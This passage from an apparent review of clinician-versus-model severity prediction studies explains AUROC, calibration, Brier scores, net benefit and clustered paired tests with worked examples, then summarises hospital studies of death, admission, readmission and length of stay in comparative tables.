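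The gap is also about as large as the variation in the blood test. Chou cites surveys in which laboratory results varied by 2% to 6%, or 0.21 to 0.64 mg/dL at a typical level of 10.6. This variation affects the clinicians' and the models' errors alike, so it cannot explain the gap. But a doctor who would ignore a 0.3 mg/dL difference between two tests on the same sample has little reason to act on the same difference between two predictions.

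Large errors could matter more than typical ones. The clinicians' mean error (1.38) was well above their median error (1.10), so some predictions were far off. The models' errors roughly doubled as the starting level rose from 0 to 20 mg/dL, so they were largest where treatment decisions are most likely. A more useful comparison would count how often clinicians and models each wrongly predicted whether a baby would exceed the treatment level. The 210 predictions are too few for that, because if 4% of those babies exceeded the level, as in the larger group, there would be only eight or nine of them.

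### Two forecasters with the same AUROC

Most severity outcomes are events, such as death, so the prediction is a probability. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 patients die. Forecasters A and B classify the same 20 patients as high risk. Eight of those 20 die, as do 2 of the other 80. The forecasters differ only in the probabilities they assign to the two groups.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Always 10% |
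|---|---|---|---|
| Risk given to the 20 patients (8 die) | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Risk given to the 80 patients (2 die) | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths predicted in total | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0675 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

AUROC measures discrimination. To calculate it, pair every patient who died with every patient who survived, and count how often the one who died had the higher risk:

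AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the 10 deaths with each of the 90 survivors gives 900 pairs. The 8 deaths in the high-risk group are correctly ordered against the 78 survivors in the low-risk group, in 8 × 78 = 624 pairs. Another 8 × 12 + 2 × 78 = 252 pairs are ties because both patients are in the same group, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (624 + 126) / 900 = 0.833. It is the same for both forecasters because it depends only on the order of the risks.

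The C-index does the same for survival times, as *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, explains. It uses only the pairs in which researchers know who died first. Suppose one patient dies after two months, another dies after six, and a third leaves the study alive after four. The first patient can be paired with both of the others, but nobody knows whether the third outlived the second, so that pair doesn't count. Researchers can also calculate a C-index for a clinician who estimates survival times, because the estimates rank the patients.

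Calibration is where the forecasters differ. Of the patients to whom A gives a 40% risk, 40% die. Of those to whom B gives 80%, also 40% die. The simplest check is the ratio of observed to expected events:

observed / expected = number of events / sum of the predicted probabilities

The ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 10 / 10 = 1 for A and 10 / 20 = 0.5 for B, so B predicts twice as many deaths as occur. The ratio can hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for some patients and too low for others. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency of the outcome at each level of predicted risk. A plot for clinicians needs many predictions, because if a doctor has given a risk of 30% to only ten patients, either two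 or four deaths among them would be unsurprising.

The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the squared-distance score from the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, with y as 1 for a death and 0 for survival:

Brier score = ((p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²) / n

A = (8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.975² + 78 × 0.025²) / 100 = 0.0675

B = (8 × 0.2² + 12 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.95² + 78 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.100

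Always predicting a 10% risk, without knowing anything about the individual patients, scores 0.090, which is better than B's score. Most of B's penalty comes from the 12 survivors to whom B gave an 80% risk. As with the bilirubin errors, the uninformed prediction is a useful baseline. A's Brier score is 25% lower than the baseline, and B's is 11% higher. A baseline is needed because the Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. If only 1 patient in 100 died, always predicting 1% would score 0.0099, which looks excellent but involves no skill.

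Mean absolute error is a poor measure for probabilities because wrong probabilities can score better than the right ones. A's error is 0.135, but a forecaster who says that nobody will die gets only 0.10. Van Calster and colleagues advise against any measure with this flaw.

B's error is easy to fix, because halving B's numbers gives A's. Researchers call this kind of correction recalibration, and they often do it when they move a model to a new hospital. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated a model for ovarian cancer and improved its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, while its AUROC stayed at 0.911. If researchers recalibrate only the model on local patients before comparing it with clinicians, they give it an advantage. They could correct the clinicians' probabilities in the same way and report the gap before and after the corrections.

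### Yes-or-no answers and the model's curve

When clinicians answer yes or no, they use a single cut-off, so researchers can calculate one sensitivity (the share of yeses among patients with the outcome) and one specificity (the share of noes among the rest). A model has a sensitivity and specificity for every cut-off, and its AUROC covers them all. Chou retrained the neural network to predict whether a baby's next result would exceed the treatment level, and its AUROC was 0.94. It identified 58% of the babies who went on to exceed the level with a cut-off of 30%, but only 25% with a cut-off of 60%.

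Comparing an AUROC calculated from a clinician's yes-or-no answers with a model's AUROC is unfair to the clinician. Suppose a doctor says that 20 of the 100 patients in the earlier example will die, and 8 of them do. Her sensitivity is 80% and her specificity is 87%, so her AUROC is the average of the two, or 0.83. Suppose also that a model gives each patient a finely graded risk and has the same sensitivity and specificity as the doctor at one cut-off. The two are equally good at that cut-off, but if the model's risks follow bell curves of equal width among patients who die and patients who survive, its AUROC is about 0.92. The whole difference arises because the doctor's answers create many ties, and each tie counts as half.

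A fairer method is to put the doctor's operating point on the model's ROC curve. This curve plots the model's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every cut-off. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the doctor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, here 80% and 13%.
2. Mark them as a point on the same axes as the curve.
3. Read the model's sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 13%. If the point lies above the curve, the doctor caught more patients than the model for the same number of false alarms. If it lies below, the model caught more.
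4. Redraw the patients at random many times, with replacement, and repeat the calculation to get a confidence interval for the difference.

López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) plotted intensive care clinicians this way in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, and most of the points were on or below the curve. But they had four clinicians and only 20 cases. About 15% of the patients in the full data died in hospital, so a random 20 would include about three deaths, and catching one more or one fewer would change a clinician's sensitivity by 33 percentage points.

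The model's cut-off can change the gap even when the clinicians' answers stay the same. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the average human reader found 87.5% of cancers, and the AI found 88.7% at the cut-off its developer recommended. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to match the readers' specificity, the AI found 92.1%, which widened the gap from 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

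Studies differ in how they choose the model's cut-off. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers nine studies with usable counts. Three set the cut-off to match a human reader's specificity, and four used one from the vendor or the model itself. The other two picked the cut-off that worked best on the test data, which makes the model look better than it is.

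Alternatively, clinicians can give graded answers, which produce an ROC curve for each clinician. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), radiologists' finely graded scores for mammograms gave an AUROC of 0.934, which can fairly be compared with a model's. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, write that five levels are enough for an individual curve, but they object to graded scales for questions that doctors normally answer with yes or no, because the results may not reflect how doctors work. This is less of a problem for severity, since clinicians already think of patients as more or less ill.

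### Net benefit at a treatment threshold

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether catching one more patient is worth ten more false alarms. Net benefit builds that judgement into the measure. It starts from the treatment threshold t, the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the last term to an exchange rate. A doctor who would treat at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of what a true positive adds. A low threshold suits a cheap and safe response, such as an extra set of observations, and a high threshold suits a dangerous or scarce one.

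For the two forecasters, the net benefit at three thresholds is as follows. Treating nobody always scores zero.

| | Threshold 4% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 0.063 | 0.067 | −0.040 |
| Treat everyone | 0.063 | 0 | −0.800 |

At a 10% threshold, both forecasters lead to treatment for the same 20 patients, and the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 1/9 = 0.067, equivalent to finding 6.7 deaths per 100 patients with no false alarms. At 4%, B's lower group (5%) is also above the threshold, so a doctor who follows B treats everyone. At 50%, a doctor who follows A treats nobody, but one who follows B treats 20 patients, 12 of them unnecessarily, which does more harm than having no forecast. Poor calibration therefore matters only at some thresholds.

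Net benefit also lets researchers compare yes-or-no answers with a model's probabilities, because both produce counts of true and false positives. But the clinicians need to know the threshold. If a doctor says yes only when she thinks death is more likely than not, and the researchers score her at a threshold of 10%, she will lose points for patients she would have treated. Researchers could ask "Is this patient's risk above 10%?" instead of "Will this patient die?"

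Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, along with the AUROC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They add that measures such as the Brier score are more useful when the aim is to compare predictions, as it is here.

### Paired tests and clustering

Clinicians and a model usually predict for the same patients, so the analysis should compare them patient by patient. In the bilirubin study, this meant subtracting the network's error from the clinician's error on each prediction, averaging the 210 differences and calculating an interval from their spread, which gave 0.18 to 0.45 mg/dL. If Chou had treated the errors as coming from two separate groups of babies, the interval would have been about 0.10 to 0.54. Pairing narrows the interval because some babies are hard for both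 clinicians and the network to predict, and subtraction removes much of that shared difficulty.

The same method works for the Brier score, with squared errors instead of absolute ones. For yes-or-no answers, researchers use McNemar's test, which counts only the patients on whom the clinician and model disagree, as in the NYUTron example. An AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, so researchers compare two AUROCs with DeLong's test, which accounts for both coming from the same patients, or by resampling the patients at random.

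These methods assume that the differences are independent of each other, which is often wrong. A cautious nurse may overestimate every baby's level, so ten predictions from her contain less information than one each from ten nurses. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of predictions per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in the error gap that lies between clinicians.

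Chou recorded each clinician's role but not who made which prediction, so nobody can apply this correction to the bilirubin data. If 21 clinicians had made ten predictions each and ρ were 0.1, the variance would be 1.9 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 0.13 to 0.51. With a ρ of 0.3, it would be about 0.06 to 0.58. If only five clinicians had made all the predictions, even a ρ of 0.1 would bring the lower end of the interval almost to zero. The network therefore probably did do better, but the size of its advantage is less certain than the published interval suggests. Several clinicians may also have predicted the same blood test, which would add another kind of clustering.

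Researchers who do record identities can use versions of the standard tests that allow for clustering. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), which compares radiologists with language models, uses DeLong's method for clustered data. A study should also state whether its interval applies only to the clinicians who took part or to others like them, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) recommends. An interval for other clinicians has to include the variation between clinicians, and a handful of participants gives only a rough estimate of that variation.

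### The average clinician, the best clinician and the panel

"The model beat the clinicians" can mean that it beat a typical clinician, the best one, or all of them together. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared an AI with seven reviewers at detecting prolonged seizures in brain-wave recordings. The reviewers' sensitivities ranged from 12.5% to 100%, and the AI's was 87.5%. The AI caught more cases than the least sensitive reviewer and fewer than the most sensitive one, who also raised more false alarms. Only eight recordings showed the condition.

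The average clinician is the right comparison if the hospital wants to know how the model compares with whoever is on duty. For errors in a number or a probability, the average is straightforward. For yes-or-no answers, averaging everyone's sensitivity and specificity makes clinicians look worse than they are. Suppose one doctor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and another has 60% and 95%. They may be equally skilled, with the first quicker to say yes. Their average is 77.5% on both measures. But on a smooth curve through both doctors' points, a specificity of 77.5% goes with a sensitivity of about 87%. A model with that curve would appear to beat the average doctor's sensitivity by about ten percentage points, although neither doctor is any worse than the model.

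Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review in which at least 70% of studies comparing clinicians with AI averaged the clinicians' sensitivity and specificity or used measures derived from those averages. They recommend instead fitting a summary ROC curve to all the clinicians' points, as researchers already do when combining studies of diagnostic tests. When they did this for a comparison of 22 dermatologists with a skin-cancer model, the dermatologists' area under the curve was 0.97 and the model's was 0.94. The original average had put the dermatologists below the model's curve. The correction is sound and can reverse a result, but the exact value of 0.97 is uncertain because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the points off a published figure and a summary curve extends to cut-offs that no dermatologist used.

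Researchers who claim that a model exceeds human skill should compare it with the best clinician. They should identify that clinician on one set of patients and make the comparison on another, because a top score may be partly luck. This may be true of the senior physician who beat NYUTron.

A panel, which pools several clinicians' predictions, is usually harder for a model to beat than its typical member. Suppose a nurse predicts that a baby's bilirubin will be 9 mg/dL, a doctor predicts 12, and it turns out to be 10. Their errors are 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. The average of their predictions, 10.5, has an error of 0.5 because one guessed too low and the other too high. If three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Clinicians who trained together and read the same notes will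 share some mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

Researchers can pool graded scores by taking the mean or the median. In *Statistical evaluation of reader variability*, a study of five readers who scored scans of tissue for cancer, the two methods gave almost identical AUROCs (0.922 and 0.923). Applying a cut-off to the median gives the same result as a majority vote. If a panel's majority view is the reference standard, as it was for the seizure reviewers, the panel can't also be compared with the model. Severity studies can avoid this problem when the outcome is a death or a laboratory result.

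Chou's figure of 1.38 mg/dL is the average error of single predictions, so it describes a typical clinician working alone. Averaging the predictions of a nurse, a resident and an attending for the same baby might have brought the error closer to the network's 1.06 mg/dL, but the study did not test this. Wards might convene a panel for decisions about intensive care, though few could do so for every blood test.

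## What the comparison studies have found

Until about 2015, studies comparing doctors with formulas mostly tested short rules or points scores, which rarely did better than the doctors. Newer studies mostly test models trained on thousands of records, and these models have usually matched clinicians or done somewhat better. A few studies report very large gaps, but some of these come mainly from how the researchers scored the clinicians' answers.

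### Simple rules against doctors

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared doctors with a rule on the same patients. The review is about diagnosis, and 15 of the studies concern blood clots in the lungs or legs. It is still relevant to severity because the doctors were judging real patients in ordinary care, unlike many of the clinicians in Meehl's literature.

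Sanders and colleagues compared how many patients the rule and the doctors each cleared (judged not to have the disease) and how many of those patients had it. In 36 of 46 comparisons (78%), the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in nine of those 36 the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms.

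Two large studies of suspected lung clots are typical. In the first, which covered 7,940 emergency patients, doctors cleared anyone whose risk they put below 15%. They caught 69% of the clots and correctly cleared 70% of the patients without one. A points table called the Wells score did about as well, at 68% and 72%. The second study covered 8,138 patients and tested a rule called PERC, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. PERC caught 96% of the clots, while the doctors caught 71%. But PERC cleared only 24% of the patients, compared with 67% for the doctors, so following it would have meant testing far more people.

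These ties are weaker evidence of equality than they look, because "similar" means only that a statistical test found no difference, which a small study can easily miss. Sanders and colleagues also rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The most common problem was that researchers worked out the rule's answer afterwards, when they may have known the diagnosis. That favours the rule, yet the rules seldom did better than the doctors. However, in 33 of the 46 comparisons the study had doctors collect data in a structured way, which may have included the rule's own items and improved their judgement.

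In *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023) cite seven studies and conclude that simple points-based scores are generally less accurate than physicians and nurses at predicting death in hospital. They also note that none of the 24 machine-learning studies reviewed by Muralitharan and colleagues compared a model with clinicians' predictions about real patients.

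### Death and deterioration in hospital

One of the first trained models to be tested against clinicians predicted deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on 1,244 emergency patients in Maastricht, the Netherlands, and tested on 100 others. The model used measurements and laboratory results from the first two hours to predict who would die within 31 days. Two consultants and two residents in acute internal medicine made the same prediction from a simulated health record, without seeing the patients.

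The model identified 92% of the deaths and the physicians identified 72% on average, with similar specificity (78% and 74%). Only 13 of the 100 patients died, so the model's 92% means 12 deaths out of 13, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 99%. The published interval, 87% to 95%, is narrower than even 100 deaths would justify. Van Doorn and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians might have done better if they could have seen the patients.

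Verma and colleagues avoided that handicap by asking clinicians about patients in their care. On weekdays between April and August 2019, a research assistant asked nurses, residents and attending physicians on the general medical ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto which of their patients were "likely to die or require ICU care" during the stay. The 172 clinicians made 3,374 predictions over 960 hospital stays, and 61 of the stays ended in death or included a transfer to intensive care. The hospital had no warning system at the time, so the clinicians' judgement was unaided.

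The model was a neural network that recalculated each patient's risk every six hours. The researchers had set its cut-off in advance to give about two false alarms for each true alarm, because ward staff said they could tolerate no more. They compared each clinician's answer with the highest risk the model had calculated for the patient in the previous 48 hours.

The AUROC was 0.77 for the model and 0.64 for the clinicians, but this comparison favors the model because the clinicians gave only yes-or-no answers. The study's breakdown of agreements and disagreements implies that the clinicians flagged about 65 of the 960 patients and caught about 21 of the 61 who deteriorated. Their sensitivity was therefore about 34% and their specificity about 95%, and their AUROC is the average of the two. At its own cut-off, the model flagged about 34 patients and caught about 15 of those who deteriorated.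 If the researchers had scored the model on those yes-or-no answers, its AUROC would have been about 0.61.

Verma and colleagues also reported the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision and is high only when both are high. The clinicians scored 0.33 and the model 0.32, so it is more accurate to call the result a tie. The F1 score for NEWS, the points system from the ward example, was 0.12.

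The clinicians and the model tied overall but differed on the two outcomes. The clinicians flagged about 16 of the 37 patients who died, and the model flagged about 10. Each flagged about six of the 31 patients who went to intensive care, but the model did so with half as many flags. Doctors probably know which patients are near the end of life and which have decided against further treatment, and much of that may be missing from vital signs and laboratory results. With so few events, the results for each outcome are only suggestive. Four of the researchers had co-invented a similar warning system that a start-up company acquired, although the results did not particularly favor the model.

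*The simple observational critical care studies* (Cox, Onrust and colleagues, 2021) tested predictions by intensive care staff in Groningen without comparing them with a model's. For each new patient, a student, a nurse and a physician predicted within three hours of admission whether the patient would survive the hospital stay. Of 827 patients, 22% died, but the students predicted death for only 11%, the nurses for 15% and the physicians for 17%. The AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate patients who die from those who survive, was 0.61 for students, 0.62 for nurses and 0.68 for physicians.

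Intensive care staff in Ghent did much better than those in Groningen. Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*, asked nurses and physicians to estimate the probability of survival for each of 162 surgical patients. For death in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.85 for nurses and 0.90 for physicians. The patients differed from those in Groningen, and the confidence intervals are wide (0.73 to 0.97 for the nurses) because only about 20 patients died in intensive care. Even so, the difference between the two sets of results is large enough to suggest that clinicians convey more of what they know when asked for a probability than when asked for a yes or no.

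### Months ahead: cancer and readmission

Doctors who treat advanced cancer have to estimate survival because the choice between more chemotherapy and comfort care depends on it. *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time*, a study by Michael Gensheimer and colleagues at Stanford University, compared three ways of estimating survival for 899 patients who had radiotherapy for metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). In one, each patient's own radiation oncologist estimated life expectancy in 2015 or 2016. In another, the researchers' model, trained on 14,600 patients, used notes, laboratory values and vital signs.

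Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported a C-index of 0.70 for the model, 0.67 for the physicians and 0.64 for a traditional model with few predictors. The gap is small, and the results fit the older pattern in which doctors outperform simple formulas.

A later study at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, found a much larger gap. Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, added a compulsory question to the software oncologists use to order treatment, asking whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. Between December 2019 and August 2021, 57 physicians and 17 advanced practice clinicians gave 3,099 answers about 2,041 patients with metastatic tumours. A model trained on 28,484 patients ran in the background, and the clinicians and the model made their predictions without access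 to each other's.

The AUROC was 0.81 for the model and 0.60 for the oncologists, but the oncologists' figure again comes from yes-or-no answers. For a fairer comparison, the researchers set the model's cut-off so that it caught the same share of deaths as the oncologists, about 30%. At that cut-off, 60% of the patients the model flagged died within three months, compared with 35% of those the oncologists flagged. The gap in precision was clear for breast and gastrointestinal cancers, but could have been due to chance for lung, genitourinary and rare cancers.

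The model's advantage came mostly from patients who were close to death. When Zachariah and colleagues left out all visits in the last 36 days of life, the model and the oncologists were about equally precise. This matters because the hospital wanted the question to prompt conversations about the goals of treatment, which are more useful months before death than weeks before it. The setting may also have discouraged oncologists from answering frankly, since the question appeared when they were ordering a new treatment, and few doctors order chemotherapy for someone they expect to die soon.

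The oncologists also seldom changed their answers. They answered the question more than once for 708 patients and changed their answer for only 31 of them, although the correct answer changed for 155. A model recalculates the risk from new results each time, and its earlier estimates don't influence the new one.

In *Man vs. Machine*, clinicians predicted readmission as well as an existing model that used the electronic record. The study surveyed 106 clinicians at an American safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The clinicians rated the risk of readmission within 30 days on a five-point scale for 1,183 hospital stays, 21% of which led to a readmission. The C-statistic, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.66 for both the clinicians and the model.

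Although the scores were equal, the clinicians missed more readmissions and the model gave more false alarms. When the researchers divided the answers into high and low risk, the clinicians caught 44% of readmissions with a specificity of 79%, while the model caught 75% with a specificity of 49%. Readmission also depends only partly on severity, and can be affected by housing, money and help at home, which a clinician may hear about but the record often omits.

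### What has followed since 2025

The largest comparison so far took place in the emergency departments of six hospitals in Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 574 triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, predicted whether each adult would be admitted. Their predictions covered 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. The nurses were compared with a machine learning model trained on earlier visits in a data set of 1.8 million.

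The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, which is about four more correct predictions per 100 patients. With so many patients, chance can't explain the difference. The model also correctly predicted more of the admissions (71% against 65%), and more of its positive predictions were correct (61% against 52%).

However, the model's inputs included the urgency level (1 to 5) that the triage nurse had just assigned and the nurse's written notes. The urgency level, age and medical history were the three strongest single predictors. The study was therefore partly comparing a nurse's quick yes or no with a model that had the same nurse's more considered assessment and the patient's history. That is a sensible way to build a model, but it doesn't show that a computer could make the prediction without the nurse. Admission, like discharge in Leuven, also depends on a colleague's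 decision.

Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, compared their model with the expected discharge dates that staff at Oxford's hospitals sometimes enter in the record during routine practice. They checked those dates against what happened between November 2023 and October 2024, sorting the remaining length of stay into four bands. They ran the model on the data available when staff entered each date.

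For planned admissions, staff chose the right length-of-stay band about as often as the model did (58.5% and 56.6%). For emergency admissions, the model was right 44.2% of the time and staff 40.2%. Most staff errors were underestimates, and more than half of their predicted discharge dates for emergency patients were too early. Staff correctly identified 2% of the emergency patients who stayed for more than two weeks, while the model identified 37%. Staff were more accurate than the model for emergency stays that ended within six days.

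There are two reasons to treat the emergency result with care. An expected date may be partly a target that staff set to organise the discharge. The model also used diagnosis codes that the hospital assigned only at discharge, although Wei and colleagues argue that clinicians would probably have known the diagnoses earlier. The more practical difference was that staff had entered dates for only 3% of planned admissions and 5% of emergency ones, whereas the model could make a prediction for every patient every day.

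Bao, Wu and colleagues published the newest comparison, *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, in November 2026. They built an agent called Decision2Care, a program that decides which of a patient's records to read, requests them one at a time, and then gives a probability of death. They tested it on American hospital records, making each prediction eight hours after the patient arrived in the emergency department. In 8,565 cases covering eight conditions, including sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia, its AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.87.

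Three intensive care clinicians then predicted the outcomes of 72 of these cases. They had every record available to the agent, a median of 124 per case, while the agent chose to read about half of them. The researchers had deliberately included extra cases that the agent got wrong, so they weighted the results to match the original mix of cases. After weighting, the agent's AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.90, and the clinicians' ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. For death within 90 days, the agent's was 0.84, and the clinicians' ranged from 0.82 to 0.89.

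The agent tied with specialists who had plenty of information, a harder test than the comparison with physicians in Maastricht. But 72 cases are too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.90 from one of 0.93, and the clinicians never saw the patients. In 20 of the 33 cases where the agent's 90-day prediction was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too, which suggests that the records lacked the information needed to predict those outcomes. The agent's requests took a median of about two seconds per case, while a clinician's prediction took more than three minutes.

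### The results side by side

| Study | Patients | Clinicians and their answers | Outcome | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Doorn and colleagues | 100 with sepsis, Maastricht | 4 physicians, from charts, yes or no | Death within 31 days | AUROC 0.74 | AUROC 0.85 |
| Verma and colleagues | 960 ward stays, Toronto | 172 nurses and doctors, own patients, yes or no | Death or intensive care during the stay | AUROC 0.64, F1 0.33 | AUROC 0.77, F1 0.32 |
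| *Automated model versus treating physician* | 899 with metastatic cancer, Stanford | Each patient's radiation oncologist, life expectancy | Survival time | C-index 0.67 | C-index 0.70 |
| Zachariah and colleagues | 2,041 with metastatic cancer, California | 74 oncology clinicians, own patients, yes or no | Death within 3 months | Precision 35% | Precision 60% at the same sensitivity |
| *Man vs. Machine* | 1,183 stays, safety-net hospital | 106 clinicians, during care, five-point scale | Readmission within 30 days | AUROC 0.66 | AUROC 0.66 |
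| Nover and colleagues | 46,912 emergency visits, New York | 574 triage nurses, yes or no | Admission | 81.6% correct | 85.4% correct |
| Wei and colleagues | 16,027 predictions, Oxford | Ward staff, discharge date | Remaining stay, in four bands | 58.5% correct (planned), 40.2% (emergency) | 56.6% correct (planned), 44.2% (emergency) |
| Bao and colleagues | 72 emergency cases, United States | 3 intensive care clinicians, from full charts | Death within 30 days | AUROC 0.88 to 0.93 | AUROC 0.90 |

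### Yes-or-no answers and large gaps

The biggest differences in AUROC, 0.21 at City of Hope and 0.13 in Toronto, come from studies that compared clinicians' yes-or-no answers with a model's graded risks. In the readmission study, clinicians had an AUROC of 0.66 on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the same answers to high and low risk, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals the AUROC for a two-category answer, was 0.61. In Maastricht, the AUROCs of both the physicians and the model match the average of sensitivity and specificity, so both were scored on two-category answers and the gap between them doesn't come from a difference in scoring.

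Five of the studies can be compared more fairly by counting how many cases clinicians and algorithms would each catch, and how many false alarms each would raise, among 1,000 similar patients. The figures below are calculated from the published sensitivities, specificities and precisions.

| Prediction | Patients with the outcome | Clinicians: caught | Clinicians: false alarms | Model: caught | Model: false alarms |
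|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from sepsis, Maastricht | 130 | 94 | 226 | 120 | 191 |
| Death or intensive care, Toronto | 64 | 22 | 46 | 15 | 20 |
| Death from cancer, City of Hope | about 150 | 45 | 85 | 42 | 28 |
| Readmission, safety-net hospital | 208 | 91 | 166 | 156 | 405 |
| Admission, Mount Sinai | 195 | 126 | 115 | 138 | 90 |

The model is better on both counts in Maastricht and at Mount Sinai. At City of Hope it catches almost as many deaths as the clinicians with a third of the false alarms, a real advantage but a smaller one than the AUROCs suggest. Neither side is clearly better in Toronto or at the safety-net hospital. The clinicians in Toronto and the model at the safety-net hospital catch more patients, but they raise about four extra false alarms for each extra patient caught. A hospital that responds to an alarm with a phone call would probably accept that many false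 alarms, but one that responds with an intensive care bed would not.

Yes-or-no answers can't explain every gap in accuracy between clinicians and models. In the bilirubin study, both predicted a number, and the models' errors were still clearly smaller. Bilirubin levels follow a fairly regular course that depends on a few recorded facts, and anything else the clinicians knew seems to have added little. Death on a medical ward depends more on things that staff may know but not record, and in Toronto the clinicians predicted it better than the model did. The studies are too few and too different to test properly whether unrecorded information explains these results, but the pattern fits Meehl's argument that to beat a formula, a clinician needs information the formula lacks.

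### Bedside, horizon and experience

Studies in which clinicians judge from charts alone should favour the model. The Maastricht study and the small NYUTron test fit this expectation, but in Decision2Care the three clinicians did about as well as the model. The most likely reasons are that they had the complete record and were intensive care specialists judging critically ill patients. How much of the record clinicians receive may therefore matter as much as whether they are at the bedside.

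Studies at the bedside have mostly found small gaps or none between clinicians and algorithms, but seeing patients in person doesn't always make up for the disadvantage clinicians have when they work from charts. The nurses in Leuven, for example, still did worse than the model.

Predicting further ahead is harder for both clinicians and algorithms, but it does not clearly change the gap between them. In the Decision2Care study, the AUROCs of both the agent and the clinicians were lower at 90 days than at 30. In Groningen, the physicians' AUROC was 0.68 for both death in hospital and death within six months. The exceptions are the two studies in which clinicians were too optimistic. At City of Hope, the model's advantage was concentrated in the last weeks of life, when the oncologists had not yet recognised that death was close. In Oxford, it was concentrated among patients who stayed much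 longer than staff had expected.

More experienced clinicians did not consistently make better predictions. In Maastricht the consultants correctly predicted more deaths than the residents, but in Toronto the residents' F1 score (0.38) was about the same as the attending physicians' (0.37). The nurses' score was lower (0.27), though Verma and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare the groups. In Groningen, students with as little as one year of training were not significantly less accurate than the nurses or physicians. Performance differed more between Groningen's yes-or-no answers and Ghent's probabilities than between Groningen's students and physicians.

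### Who built the model

In seven of the eight studies in the results table, the researchers who ran the comparison had also built the model. They decided what it would predict, which data it would use and, in most cases, what the clinicians would be asked. People with reason to hope that the model would do well therefore made nearly every choice that affected the fairness of the comparison. This doesn't make the results wrong. The teams in Toronto and Oxford reported ties as well as wins, and Bao and colleagues chose cases that were hard for their own agent.

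Six of those seven teams also tested the model in the hospital or hospital group whose records they had used to train it. The training data reflect the local patients, laboratory habits and admission policies, so the model may be less accurate elsewhere. Sanders and colleagues included a rule only if researchers had tested it on patients from a different period, place or setting, and in those studies the rules and clinicians usually tied. The rules were also much simpler than today's models, so the reviews and the newer studies differ in more than who did the testing.

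Of the eight studies, only the readmission study used an existing, previously validated model, and it found no gap in AUROC. One study can't establish that independent tests give smaller gaps, but it is a reason for a hospital to run its own comparison before relying on a developer's figures. A hospital that trains a model on its own records can reasonably expect results closer to those in the table, because most of these teams built their models that way.

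## How clinicians' own decisions shape the data

Studies that compare clinicians with models usually score both against hospital records, much of which clinicians create while treating the patients. Clinicians decide which tests to order and which patients to treat, and these decisions affect the model's inputs, what happens to the patients and which outcomes are recorded. A model can therefore score better or worse than clinicians for reasons unrelated to how well either predicts.

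### Orders that reveal suspicion

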